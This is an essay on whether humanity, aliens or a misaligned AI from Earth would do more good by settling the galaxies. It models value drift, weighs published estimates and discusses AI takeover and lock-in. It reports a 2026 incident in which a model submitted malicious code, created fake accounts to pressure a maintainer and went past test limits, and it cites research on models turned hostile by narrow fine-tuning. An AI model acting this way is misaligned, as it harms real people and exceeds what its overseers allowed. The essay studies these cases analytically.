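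Someone who can't settle these questions can look for actions that do well on both views. Finnveden points out that making humanity's future better is equally valuable however many aliens it displaces, but making that future more likely is worth less if the aliens are good. Suppose humanity has an 80% chance of surviving to expand. Raising that chance by ten percentage points is worth 0.1R if aliens would create nothing of value, but only 0.016R if they would do as well as humans. Raising uH from 1 to 1.1 is worth 0.08R in both cases.

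People can also leave the question to descendants who may understand it better. Brauner and Grosse-Holz estimate the value of letting those descendants decide against settling space if it looks harmful. In their model, the value of the future has a 90% chance of lying between −0.9 and 0.9, and this option adds only 0.07. The gain is small because descendants who cared enough to stop would probably have settled space fairly well anyway, and those who would do the most harm would be unlikely to stop.

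## Whether distant human descendants would be closer to us than aliens are

The similarity argument assumes that humanity's descendants will inherit human culture and brains. This is a safe assumption for our grandchildren, but settlers would need at least 100 million years to reach a galaxy 100 million light-years away. Humans and mice had a common ancestor more recently than that. If values can change as much as mammals have, the settlers who arrive might be as foreign to us as any alien.

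### A half-life for values

Suppose we score similarity to present human values from 0 to 1. Aliens score f, a floor that all evolved minds share because their ancestors had to avoid injury, find food and deal with rivals. Human descendants start at 1, and the part that only descent explains, 1 − f, halves every h years:

Similarity after t years = f + (1 − f) × 2^(−t/h)

With a half-life of 1,000 years, about 0.1% of the inherited part remains after 10,000 years. If lock-in stops the drift after 200 years, about 87% remains for as long as the lock-in lasts.

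| Half-life (h) | Drift stops after 200 years | After 10,000 years | After 1 million years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 years | 25% | almost none | almost none |
| 1,000 years | 87% | 0.1% | almost none |
| 100,000 years | 99.9% | 93% | 0.1% |
| 1 million years | 99.99% | 99.3% | 50% |

Nobody has measured h, and a single number can't really describe how values change. But the table shows that the date when drift stops matters as much as its speed.

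The difference is large enough to decide whether human expansion is worth much. An anti-realist might judge by present values and use the similarity score as a rough measure of value per unit of resources. With f at 0.2, a half-life of 1,000 years and a replacement share of 0.84, human expansion is then worth 0.73R if drift stops after 200 years, when uH is about 0.9, but only 0.03R if drift stops after 10,000 years.

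Humanity's distant descendants could end up less like us than aliens are. If they redesigned their own minds, they might lose something that every evolved animal has, such as the capacity to enjoy anything.

### Forty years of survey answers

The World Values Survey, which has covered representative samples of many countries since 1981, provides the widest data on changing values. In a 2024 analysis, which Robin Hanson discusses in *World Value Drift*, Joshua Conrad Jackson and Danila Medvedev measured how far apart countries' average answers were in each of the survey's seven rounds. They used the 40 questions that appeared in every round and data from 406,185 people in the 76 countries with at least two rounds of data.

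Countries' answers diverged on 27 of the 40 questions, with the largest increases in variation on questions about tolerance and obedience. Variation between countries grew by 141% on whether homosexuality is justifiable, and by 42% on whether obedience is an important quality in children. In Australia, the share of people who named obedience fell from 39% to 18% between the first and last surveys, while in Pakistan it rose from 32% to 49%.

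Growing wealth did not change values in the same direction and at the same speed everywhere. Between 2000 and 2020, income per person roughly doubled in both Canada and Hong Kong, from about $25,000 to $50,000. Acceptance of homosexuality rose in both places, but the gap between them widened by half. Meanwhile, neighbouring countries' values became more alike. This weakens the case for expecting industrial aliens to adopt liberal values simply by getting rich, since even human societies have not reliably done so.

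The study measures the distance between contemporaries, not between people and their ancestors, so we can't get h from it. Two countries' values can diverge while both stay close to their own past values, or converge while both move far from them. The divergence also slowed. Among 33 countries with data from all three decades, values were further apart in the 2000s than in the 1990s, but Jackson and Medvedev found no significant change between the 2000s and the 2010s.

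### Why decades say little about deep time

Forty years is 1/25,000 of a million years, and extrapolating that far could go badly wrong even with perfect data. Suppose half of what descendants inherit has a half-life of 100 years and the rest has a half-life of a million years. After a century, about 75% remains. A researcher who fitted a single half-life to that century would get about 240 years and predict that essentially nothing would be left after 10,000 years, when about half would actually remain.

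Change can also reverse. In *The Pace of Cultural Evolution* (2012), the archaeologist Charles Perreault found that material culture appears to change more slowly when the measurements are further apart in time. In his statistical model, the rate is roughly 15 to 40 times lower over an interval a hundred times as long. Random wandering would lower it tenfold and fluctuation around a fixed point would lower it a hundredfold, so the actual pattern seems to be somewhere in between. But these measurements are of objects, and nobody has a comparable record of values.

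The *Iliad*, which is about 2,700 years old, suggests that some human emotions and values change more slowly than others. Near its end, King Priam kisses the hands of the man who killed his son and begs for the body. Readers today understand his grief without explanation. But the poem also treats captured women as prizes for warriors to quarrel over, which most readers now find repellent.

In *Humans in Funny Suits*, Eliezer Yudkowsky gives a biological reason why part of human nature changes slowly. Sexual reproduction reshuffles genes in every generation, so a complicated adaptation can work reliably only if nearly everyone has the genes for it. If an emotion depended on ten separate genes and half the population carried each one, only about one person in a thousand would have all ten. Yudkowsky therefore expects basic emotions to be common to all human cultures but not to aliens. He says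 the same of the facial expressions that go with them, although psychologists dispute how uniform those are. This constraint would end once people could edit genes or copy and alter minds directly, which they could presumably do long before reaching another galaxy.

Institutions can slow drift too. *What Is Lock-In?* notes that William MacAskill uses ancient China's Hundred Schools of Thought to illustrate value lock-in. Several philosophies competed for rulers' favour until the Han dynasty adopted Confucianism as its official doctrine in the second century BC. It kept a privileged position, with interruptions, for most of the next 2,000 years. But scholars reinterpreted it heavily in that time, so its values changed more than the survival of its name suggests.

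### Strange descendants as the normal case

In *AI Fear Is Mostly Fear of Future*, Hanson argues that our descendants will seem alien to us and that this is not unusual. He assumes that human cultures are very flexible, that they have changed over the last 100,000 years at roughly the pace of technology and the economy, and that this pace will increase more than fiftyfold in the next century or so. If he is right, people with very different values will probably arrive soon, perhaps soon enough to live alongside us and be more powerful than we are.

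If Hanson is right about the pace of change, even an early lock-in may come too late. A fiftyfold speedup would cut a half-life of 1,000 years to 20 years, so after two centuries, or ten half-lives, the inherited part would fall to 0.1% instead of 87%. But this result assumes that values keep changing in step with the economy, and the survey data give little support for such a close link. The deepest human emotions do not seem to have changed nearly as fast as technology since the Industrial Revolution.

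Hanson also argues that people have always feared change and would have voted against most of the changes that came if they had understood them in advance. In *AIs Will Be Our Mind Children* (Quillette, 2023), he extends the point to AI. He calls future AIs our descendants and considers the instinct to fight strange descendants an evolutionary mistake.

Every generation has had descendants who would have seemed foreign to it, so such change is common, but that doesn't show that nothing is lost. A medieval monk who foresaw a secular Europe would have been right, by his own standards, to mourn. Evolutionary success is also a poor standard for an anti-realist who cares about friendship or happiness, because descendants could be numerous and have neither.

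In *On Evolved Values*, Hanson describes present human values as a mess of habits and desires that people poorly understand. Given enough further selection, he expects our descendants to know plainly that they value having more descendants, since a simple, abstract goal would guide them better in varied environments. He finds this prediction disturbing. The same selection pressure could act on aliens. Each lineage would then want more descendants of its own, and a person alive today might see little reason to prefer one lineage to the other.

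### A settled galaxy that splits

Humanity's descendants may split into groups with different values. Hanson expects today's highly connected world culture to give way to fragmented interstellar colonies, according to The Generalist's *Modern Meditations*. The philosopher Émile Torres, then writing as Phil Torres, described in Nautilus how this could happen. Different planets and artificial habitats would favour different bodies. Settlers would redesign themselves faster than natural selection could change them, and each population would develop its own languages, religions and governments. Torres predicts species "not merely aliens to each other but, more significantly, alienated from each other". Some might doubt that others were conscious and so feel no duty to spare them pain.

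The half-life model supports part of this. If two branches each independently lose half of what they inherited, they have only a quarter of the original inheritance in common, so they would differ more from each other than either does from us.

Torres thinks the result would be war even if every species wanted peace. One species builds defences because it can't trust its neighbour, the neighbour takes them for preparations to attack, and both arm themselves further. On Earth, a government can stop this by punishing whoever strikes first. But a ship travelling at a quarter of the speed of light would take over 80 years to reach a planet 20 light-years away. Threats of retaliation might also fail, because among billions of species a victim might not know who had attacked. Torres concludes that people should delay settling space for as long as possible. John Danaher examines this position in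 *Thomas Hobbes in Space* (2018).

Milan Ćirković's reply, *Space colonization remains the only long-term option for humanity*, calls this picture "largely flawed and unpersuasive". He objects that Torres handles artificial life poorly, and that arguments against diversity in space are close to arguments against diversity itself. Torres also assumes that no other technological species could colonize the universe. If aliens are going to colonize it anyway, delaying our own expansion would leave much of it to them.

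Splitting into separate branches might preserve some human values, because the branches need not all drift equally fast. Suppose inherited similarity to our values halves every 1,000 years of drift, and a tenth of settlers lock in their values after 200 years while the rest drift for 10,000. The average inherited similarity is then about 8.8%, roughly 90 times what it would be if everyone drifted for 10,000 years. A few colonies that locked in their values early could account for nearly all the remaining resemblance, provided their neighbours didn't destroy them.

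### How AI could stop the drift

Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argued in a 2022 report that advanced AI could make it feasible for institutions to keep the same values for millions of years, and plausibly trillions. Human institutions change partly because officials die and their successors want something different. An AI official need not age, and engineers could copy it exactly.

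Error correction can preserve the wording of an institution's goals but not how later officials interpret them. The report proposes preserving the interpreters too. An institution could store the original AIs, or detailed simulations of human minds, and reactivate them when a new kind of case arose. It could also check its working AIs against the stored ones and replace any that had changed. Settlers could take this system with them, so a colony would not have to wait decades for orders from home. This weakens Torres's objection to a government spanning many stars.

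Such an institution would still need enough power to defeat every internal challenge, and a stronger alien civilization could destroy it. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman mainly claim that lock-in is possible, not that anyone will choose it. In *Weak Point in "Most Important Century"*, Holden Karnofsky had earlier named lock-in as a weak point in his case that this could be the most important century, and called his main treatment of it "pretty hand-wavy". Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman's report supplies much of the missing argument, but no one has tested that argument on an institution that lasted even a few centuries.

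The formula starts human descendants at a similarity of 1, which assumes that whoever controls the lock-in shares the values of the person judging. An Australian who wants children to be independent and a Pakistani who wants them to be obedient could not both start at 1. For someone who shares few values with the eventual rulers, keeping 87% of a small initial similarity might be worth less than letting values continue to drift.

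### Change we would regret and change we would endorse

The worst fault of the half-life model is that it treats every departure from present values as a loss. An empire that had locked in its values in 1700 might still practise slavery. An anti-realist who judges by the values they would hold on reflection should welcome changes that those values support. Drift is harmful when they would still reject the change on reflection, for instance if competition bred out curiosity because curious workers were slightly less productive.

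We can't tell the two apart by asking the descendants, who will mostly approve of their own values however they acquired them. Econlib (2013) quotes Hanson's prediction that later generations, if they mention us at all, will dwell on the ways we seem backward. He also expects poorer descendants to return to a morality more like that of traditional farmers. If he is right, they will probably see this change as progress, though many people today would call it a relapse.

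A better test is what caused the change. When people give up a belief because they learn it rests on a factual error, their earlier selves would probably have agreed if they had known the same facts. There is no such reason to expect agreement when the change comes from propaganda, conquest or selection for fast growth. The survey data don't separate these causes, so they can't show whether the Australians, the Pakistanis or both were drifting.

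Even a modest amount of change that we would endorse could make human expansion considerably more valuable. In the earlier example, where drift continues for 10,000 years, human expansion is worth about 0.03R. If we would endorse 30% of the change, and that share counts as fully valuable, the figure rises to about 0.27R. An early lock-in would prevent most such improvements unless it left room for further reflection, so the best arrangement might fix a way of debating values but leave the values themselves open.

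### Who can steer which future

Tyler John, an AI researcher and grantmaker with a doctorate in philosophy, disputed the Civ-Similarity Hypothesis in March 2025, posting as "tylermjohn" in the written debate that Tremlett hosted. The hypothesis is Maxime Riché's claim that human and alien civilizations would create similar value on average. John called it implausible because he has some control over what humans do and can steer them towards the futures he judges best, but has no control over aliens. He also thinks the best futures are far better than middling ones, so steering could achieve a great deal.

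Riché answered that his claim was about the average value each kind of civilization would produce, and that influence was a separate question. John denied having misunderstood and said that the human future could go many ways, with very different expected values, and that he could affect which way it went.

Riché is right that control alone does not raise the human average above the alien one. Alien planets presumably have their own reformers, and an estimate of what aliens will do should include those reformers' efforts, just as an estimate for humanity should include John's. But for an anti-realist the two cases differ, because alien reformers would steer towards their own values, which could take their civilization further from anything John wants.

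MacAskill raised a harder problem for Riché. Suppose humanity's future is worth V, but a concerted effort could raise it to V+ or lower it to V−. If aliens will match humanity, it is unclear which of the three values they will match, and picking V seems arbitrary. MacAskill would instead compare humanity's prospects with those of a randomly chosen civilization. He thinks that if people can change the value of their future, they can reasonably conclude that it is quite a bit better or worse than average. Riché replied that the differences between the three values are unimportant if they are less than about 1%, and that they may become large only when people know much more about the effects of their actions, as they might if they were choosing the values of the first superintelligent AI. They therefore still disagree about how much influence anyone has now.

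To affect distant descendants, our influence also has to last. In the same debate, Andreas Mogensen worried that the effects of efforts to improve values would fade over time unless some event locked them in. MacAskill thought lock-in this century was quite a bit more likely than extinction, because AI might enforce permanent institutions, or star systems might prove so easy to defend that whoever settled them first could keep them. Mogensen's gut reaction was that extinction is at least as likely.

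If MacAskill is right, reformers need their influence to survive only until lock-in, when it could help to determine which values last.

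## Whether a misaligned AI from Earth would be worse than the aliens it displaces

Advanced AI might lock in human values, but it might instead be misaligned and kill or disempower humanity. Such an AI could go on to settle other galaxies, which aliens could then not use. How bad this would be depends partly on what the aliens would have done with them.

### Soares's odds for aliens and machines

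In 2022, Nate Soares estimated how well the future would go in several scenarios, using outcome categories that came largely from his colleague Rob Bensinger. In one scenario, a random alien species that has kept control of its own AI takes over all the territory humanity could have reached. In another, humans build a misaligned superintelligence. The table shows Soares's odds and the probabilities they imply. The scores in the last column are invented for illustration.

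| Outcome | Meaning | Aliens | Misaligned AI | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong utopia | At least 95% of the future's potential value | 1 (1%) | close to 0 | 1 |
| Weak utopia | Less than that, but at least as good as filling the territory with glorious human civilizations | 1 (1%) | close to 0 | 0.5 |
| Pretty good | At least as good as filling it with lives like those of fairly happy people in 2022 | 40 (43%) | close to 0 | 0.1 |
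| Conscious meh | Worse than that but no worse than empty space, with a lot of conscious experience | 20 (22%) | 1 (10%) | 0.01 |
| Unconscious meh | The same, but with little or no conscious experience | 25 (27%) | 9 (90%) | 0 |
| Weak dystopia | Worse than empty space | 5 (5%) | close to 0 | −0.1 |

Soares's odds for aliens add up to 92. Multiplying each by its score and adding the results gives 1 + 0.5 + 4 + 0.2 + 0 − 0.5 = 5.2, and dividing by 92 gives an expected value of about 0.057. For the misaligned AI, the expected value is 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.001. On these figures, aliens would create more than 50 times as much value as the AI with the same resources.

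Soares calls his numbers "very rough, unstable, and off-the-cuff", and says he might revise many of them after a few more minutes' thought. The scores are just as uncertain. Most of the aliens' total comes from the "pretty good" outcome, and people disagree about how a galaxy of fairly happy lives compares with the best possible galaxy. If "pretty good" scored 0.5 and weak utopia 0.75, the aliens' expected value would rise to about 0.23. Keeping the original scores but cutting the odds of "pretty good" from 40 to 1 would lower it to about 0.025. The aliens' expected value is higher than the AI's in both cases because Soares gives the AI almost no chance of doing better than "conscious meh".

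### Why an alien might be closer to us than a machine

Soares expects aliens to do better than a misaligned AI because the processes that shaped their minds were more like those that shaped ours. Humans came to enjoy friendship and play because their ancestors had to survive and cooperate. Aliens whose ancestors faced the same pressures might enjoy something similar, even though nobody intended them to.

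A misaligned AI would have no such ancestors. Its developers would adjust billions of numbers until its output scored well on their tests, and many different goals could lead to the same scores. Soares therefore expects it to pursue something humans would find worthless, such as filling the universe with tiny molecular squiggles.

Honeybee policing and the siblicide of Nazca boobies show how much evolved animals can differ, so aliens would not necessarily share our values just because they also evolved. Soares already allows for this by giving aliens about a one-in-three chance of creating little conscious experience or something worse than nothing. His ranking holds as long as there is a reasonable chance that evolution leaves a species with some concerns we would recognise. It depends much more on his near-certainty that a misaligned AI would create almost nothing of value.

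### Why someone might prefer the machine

The ranking can also reverse for someone who gives a lot of weight to suffering. Without weak dystopia, the scores for aliens add up to 5.7 before we divide by 92. Each point we take off the score for weak dystopia lowers this total by 5. Aliens and the AI come out equal when weak dystopia scores about −1.1, and the AI comes out better if it scores lower than that.

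People who mainly want to prevent suffering might score weak dystopia far below −1.1. At −10, the expected value would be about −0.48 for aliens and still 0.001 for the AI. These people would prefer a galaxy of squiggles because it contains nobody who could be hurt, whereas aliens might create many miserable lives as well as many happy ones.

Soares's table cannot settle the matter for them, because it includes a seventh category, strong dystopia, which is about as bad as physically possible. He puts its probability "close to zero", meaning less than 0.5%, for both aliens and AI. If strong dystopia scored −100, a probability of 0.4% would subtract 0.4 from the expected value, while 0.1% would subtract 0.1. Both probabilities fit his estimate, but the difference of 0.3 is several times larger than the aliens' expected value in the original calculation.

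An indifferent machine might also cause more suffering than Soares's odds imply. Natural selection has given a wide variety of animals something like pain, which suggests that pain may be the simplest way to make a creature avoid damage. An AI that needed billions of worker robots might give them pain for the same reason. If it didn't care about suffering, it would have no reason to look for a painless alternative, and unlike in a human society, there might be nobody who wanted to help the workers. How likely this is depends on what suffering requires. If very simple programs can suffer, an AI could easily create vast numbers of suffering minds by accident, but such accidents should be rarer if suffering requires a particular kind of self-awareness.

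Misaligned AIs could differ greatly from one another. *Longtermist implications of aliens Space-Faring Civilizations* quotes William MacAskill, who wrote in 2023 that an AI promoting something that involved a lot of suffering would be much worse than one promoting something valueless. He concluded that people could make the future better or worse even if they failed to align AI.

### What an AI might learn from human culture

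In *Analyzing the moral value of unaligned AIs* (2024), Matthew Barnett disputes the idea that misaligned AI would have random goals. Developers will probably train AI largely on human writing, which is full of ideas about what is worth having. Barnett expects these ideas to strongly shape the AI's preferences, so that even a misaligned AI would want things similar to what people want. He accepts that an AI could learn human concepts without acquiring human preferences, but sees little reason to expect goals as strange as maximising paperclips.

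Barnett adds that an odd goal need not make a future worthless. A person's desire for a luxury watch doesn't seem to him much nobler than an AI's desire for a paperclip, and satisfying either desire could give pleasure to whoever holds it. If the machines were conscious, a civilization of satisfied paperclip-makers could contain a great deal of happiness. He suspects that consciousness arises naturally in sufficiently complex minds, but it is far from certain that this holds for machines.

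Barnett also expects people with an aligned AI to use it mostly to increase their own consumption. He thinks few people want to add happy minds to the universe for their own sake, and that humans mostly create other conscious beings to use them, for example as meat. He therefore expects conscious minds to be mainly a by-product of economic activity, whether humans or machines are in charge. He concludes that for a total utilitarian, who wants as much happiness as possible whoever has it, aligning AI with human preferences could be good, bad or roughly neutral.

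This argument compares AI with humans, and what it implies about aliens depends on what we value. Someone who wants specifically human goods, such as our kind of humour, has a reason to prefer the AI, because it would have been trained on millions of human jokes and aliens would have encountered none. Barnett's total utilitarian has no such reason, because an alien economy could also produce conscious minds as a by-product. If humans, aliens and misaligned AI would all create similar amounts of happiness, this utilitarian has little reason to care which of them controls a galaxy.

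Aliens would therefore share our kind of history but not our culture, while a misaligned AI would share only our culture. Which resemblance matters more depends on whether learning about a value tends to make a mind hold it. Human children learn their society's values from others, but they start with an inherited capacity for sympathy and a desire for approval. A mind without those could learn all about kindness and still not care about it.

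### Christiano's uncertain middle position

Paul Christiano is less confident than Soares or Barnett. He asks which misaligned AIs would be "good successors", meaning that he would rather give them control of the world than accept a gamble with a 90% chance of an aligned AI and a 10% chance of extinction. If forced to guess, he would say that the value of what such systems do on their own terms makes up for 25% of the expected value lost by building them. He thinks further thought could lower this estimate to 0% or raise it above 90%.

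Christiano criticises people who expect to be happy with whatever AI chooses to do. He thinks they imagine AI as humanity's children, spreading through space and making their own strange kind of art, when it would be just as accurate to imagine an automated PepsiCo filling the universe with some equivalent of profit. He also separates whether an AI deserves moral concern from whether we should be glad for it to get what it wants. An AI that can suffer deserves good treatment, but that doesn't make it suitable to rule the galaxies. Confusing these questions could be dangerous, because companies may soon be able to design AI that seems more sympathetic than people do.

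Christiano's most detailed argument for a good successor concerns a simulated civilization, a kind of AI that nobody is building. He imagines simulating Earth until evolution produces a civilization slightly less mature than ours, then showing its members the real world and putting them in charge of it. If every civilization did this instead of risking extinction, they would in effect swap homes, and Christiano thinks everyone might be better off.

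Selfish civilizations could exploit this arrangement by accepting new homes without giving up their own. To prevent that, each civilization would test the one in its simulation and hand over control only if the simulated civilization would do the same for others. Christiano admits that the plan is implausible and that it is a hopelessly impractical way to make an AI. One reader objected that predicting an alien society's behaviour might be about as hard as aligning an AI.

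This thought experiment supports Soares's ranking more than Barnett's. The simulated civilization is an attractive successor because its members evolved much as we did. That reason would apply at least as well to real aliens, but it gives much less support for trusting a machine that a company trained on text. Christiano himself strongly prefers aligned AI to any of these successors, because it would let people keep thinking before making an irreversible choice.

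The possibility of aliens also raises the value a successor needs to beat Christiano's gamble. If an aligned AI is worth 1 and an empty universe 0, the successor has to be worth more than 0.9. But if aliens would take 84% of the resources after human extinction and create half as much value per unit as an aligned AI, extinction would leave a universe worth 0.42, and the successor would need to be worth more than 0.942.

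If we treat Christiano's 25% as a value of 0.25 per unit of resources, then at the same replacement share, a misaligned AI does more good than harm only if the aliens it displaces would create less than about 0.30 per unit. Christiano finds the golden rule compelling and feels that it may apply to aliens, so he might well rate them above 0.30. His guess is 250 times the value for the AI implied by Soares's odds, but it does not settle whether aliens or the AI should have the galaxies.

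### Evidence from current models

Existing language models offer some evidence about whether learning from human culture leads to human values. In 2025, Mantas Mazeika and colleagues asked models to choose between many pairs of outcomes, and checked how well the choices fitted a single ranking. Larger models were more consistent, so they seem to have something like preferences of their own. But some models had disturbing preferences, such as valuing people's lives differently depending on their country. The developers did not want this bias, which looks more like a distorted copy of human attitudes than a random goal.

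Another experiment from 2025 suggests that misaligned values can resemble human vices. Jan Betley and colleagues gave language models extra training on examples in which an assistant gave users insecure code without warning them. One of the resulting models seemed to become something like a villain from human fiction. It gave hostile answers to questions unrelated to code, and sometimes said that AI should enslave humans.

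This supports Barnett's expectation that human writing would shape even a misaligned AI's goals, but not his optimism, because human writing contains cruelty and tyranny as well as kindness. An AI that absorbed human ideas of revenge or domination could be worse than one that wanted squiggles, especially to someone focused on suffering. If misalignment can take this form, Soares's odds of almost zero for any kind of dystopia look too low.

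The strongest evidence that moral knowledge may not guide behaviour comes from a security incident in July 2026. The UK government's AI Security Institute reported that models it was testing had taken unauthorised actions against real people (AISI, 2026). In the worst case, Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. No real-world harm resulted.

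*An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), by the model's developer, Anthropic, explains that the testers had asked the model to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. They had deliberately left internet access on, and the safeguards that normally restrict hacking were off. The model went beyond the test's intended limits in nine of 43 runs.

Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues recreated the situation in simulations to find out why (*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, 2026). The model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were only part of the test. It also frequently attacked in situations where, if asked directly, it said that attacking would harm real people. The researchers found similar results in models from other developers.

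AISI found that telling the model its target was a real, unrelated person did not make attacks less frequent. This is evidence against explaining the attacks as a factual mistake, in which the model thought the target was simulated and nobody would be harmed. In a separate investigation of several incidents, Anthropic described both a tendency to disregard or misinterpret evidence that the internet was real and a willingness to take harmful actions in the narrow pursuit of a task. The two may be connected, because a strong drive to finish a task could bias a model toward concluding that nobody will be hurt.

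These findings weaken the inference that an AI with human concepts will behave as humans do. Mythos 5 could recognise that an attack would harm people, so it had evidently learned the relevant moral ideas, but it did not reliably act on them while pursuing a task. A misaligned AI settling galaxies might similarly make its workers suffer even if it could explain why they should not.

Humans also fail to act on their stated values, as factory farming shows, so a gap between judgment and conduct does not by itself show that a machine's values are further from ours than aliens' values are. Newer models in the same family attacked less often in AISI's tests, though they also more often said that they were being tested. An AI capable of settling galaxies would be very different from these models. Developers might train it much less on human writing and much more on completing tasks, which would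 weaken the inheritance that Barnett relies on.

### Aliens that lose control of their own machines

Soares guesses that a third of technologically advanced species fail to keep control of their AI, and his odds for aliens exclude those species. He calls the problem "hard but not that hard" and expects many species to be more intelligent, more coherent or better coordinated than humans when they face it. A hive-mind species, for example, might have an advantage because it would not need to rush. Living in colonies would not be enough to give a species this advantage, since eusocial insects have plenty of internal conflict.

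Soares also considers what would happen if humans somehow never built superintelligent AI. He gives a 50% chance that evolved aliens would eventually overpower humanity, a 30% chance that misaligned AI from an alien civilization would do so, and a 20% chance that humanity would keep its territory.

If a third of alien territory belongs to misaligned AI that creates a value of 0.001 per unit of resources, and the rest to aliens that create 0.057, the average falls to about 0.038. Machines might expand faster than evolved species, because they would have fewer other uses for their resources. If each alien-built AI held twice as much territory as each evolved species, machines would hold half the territory, and the average would be about 0.029. Even if machines held 90% of alien territory, the average would be about 0.007, still several times the figure for a misaligned AI from Earth.

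On Soares's figures, alien failures reduce what is at stake but do not change the ranking. On Barnett's argument, however, an AI that learned from alien culture would inherit the aliens' ideas instead of ours, so someone who valued human goods would expect less from it than from either the aliens or a misaligned AI trained on Earth. Such a person might then prefer the misaligned AI from Earth to the mixture of alien species and machines it would displace.

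### Preventing expansion and preventing extinction

We can estimate the value of a misaligned AI's expansion by putting it in humanity's place in the replacement formula:

Value added by the AI's expansion = R × (uM − s × uA)

Here uM is the value the misaligned AI creates with each unit of resources. With uM at 0.001, uA at 0.038 and a replacement share of 0.84, its expansion is worth about −0.031R. The universe would be better off if the AI stayed on Earth after taking over than if it expanded, as long as the replacement share is above about 0.026. For someone who thinks humanity is almost certainly alone, and so puts the share at 0.01, expansion has a slightly positive value because the territory would otherwise stay nearly empty.

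An AI takeover could be worse than an asteroid that wiped out humanity if aliens would otherwise settle the galaxies the AI takes. Barnett points out that the AI, unlike the asteroid, would probably go on to build a civilization in space. Even a mediocre machine civilization may be better than none, but it could also displace aliens who would have settled those galaxies after an asteroid. One reader of Christiano's essay argued that if valuable alien life could exist within humanity's reach, a worthless AI that kept expanding would be much worse than a nuclear war that killed everyone.

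From this, Riché concludes in *Longtermist implications of aliens Space-Faring Civilizations* that people concerned with the very long term should try to make it more likely that, if a civilization from Earth expands, it has good values. The conclusion holds only if other civilizations would claim most of the resources in humanity's absence and the Civ-Similarity Hypothesis is true. In that case, merely making it more likely that some civilization from Earth expands achieves little.

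Suppose there is a 10% chance that humanity dies out without leaving a successor, a 45% chance that an aligned civilization expands from Earth and a 45% chance that a misaligned AI does. The aligned civilization creates a value of 1 per unit of resources and the AI creates 0. Aliens face the same odds, so those that expand create 0.5 on average. These figures are invented. The table compares three ways of improving the odds.

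| Change | Chance that an aligned civilization expands | Chance of alignment, given expansion from Earth | Value added (s = 0.01) | Value added (s = 0.84) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 45% | 50% | 0 | 0 |
| Humanity never dies out, and the extra 10% splits evenly | 50% | 50% | 0.050R | 0.008R |
| Half of the misaligned AIs stay on Earth | 45% | 67% | 0.001R | 0.095R |
| Half of the misaligned AIs are aligned instead | 67.5% | 75% | 0.225R | 0.225R |

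At a replacement share of 0.84, confining half of the misaligned AIs to Earth adds about 12 times as much value as preventing extinction. At a share of 0.01, preventing extinction adds about 44 times as much value as confining them. The two add equal value at a share of about 0.31. Riché does not make this direct comparison, but he would give much lower priority to reducing the risk of extinction from nuclear and biological weapons, at least on long-term grounds. He notes that there would still be ordinary reasons to prevent these disasters, since they would kill billions of people.

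Riché suggests a neglected kind of research, "Plan B AI Safety", which would aim to make misaligned AI less likely to settle space. For example, developers could give early AI systems an active desire not to colonize other star systems. If they later became confident that they could correct the AI's goals, they could remove this desire and let a well-aligned civilization expand.

The main difficulty is preserving a misaligned AI's reluctance to leave Earth. The training mistake that gave it the wrong goals might also have removed that reluctance, and more territory would help it achieve almost any goal. It might also follow the wording of the restriction by staying on Earth itself while building machines that were free to leave. Developers might find it easier to instill this narrow preference than the whole of human ethics, but nobody has shown that the preference would survive if the training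 in ethics failed.

Plan B could also do harm if the estimates behind it are wrong. If Barnett is right that misaligned AI would create as much value as aliens or humans, keeping it on Earth would lose 0.16R at a replacement share of 0.84. The loss would be larger for someone who scored weak dystopia at −10. If misaligned machines controlled a third of alien territory, uA would be about −0.32 on that scoring, and a worthless AI from Earth would add about 0.27R by keeping the aliens out. That person would want to stop an AI from spreading only if it was likely to cause suffering of its own.

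The value of preventing misalignment in the table doesn't depend on the replacement share. Even when the share is 0.84, preventing misalignment adds more than twice as much value as keeping the same number of AIs on Earth. Keeping them on Earth would be the better use of effort only if it were much easier, or if people had good reason to expect their attempts at alignment to fail.
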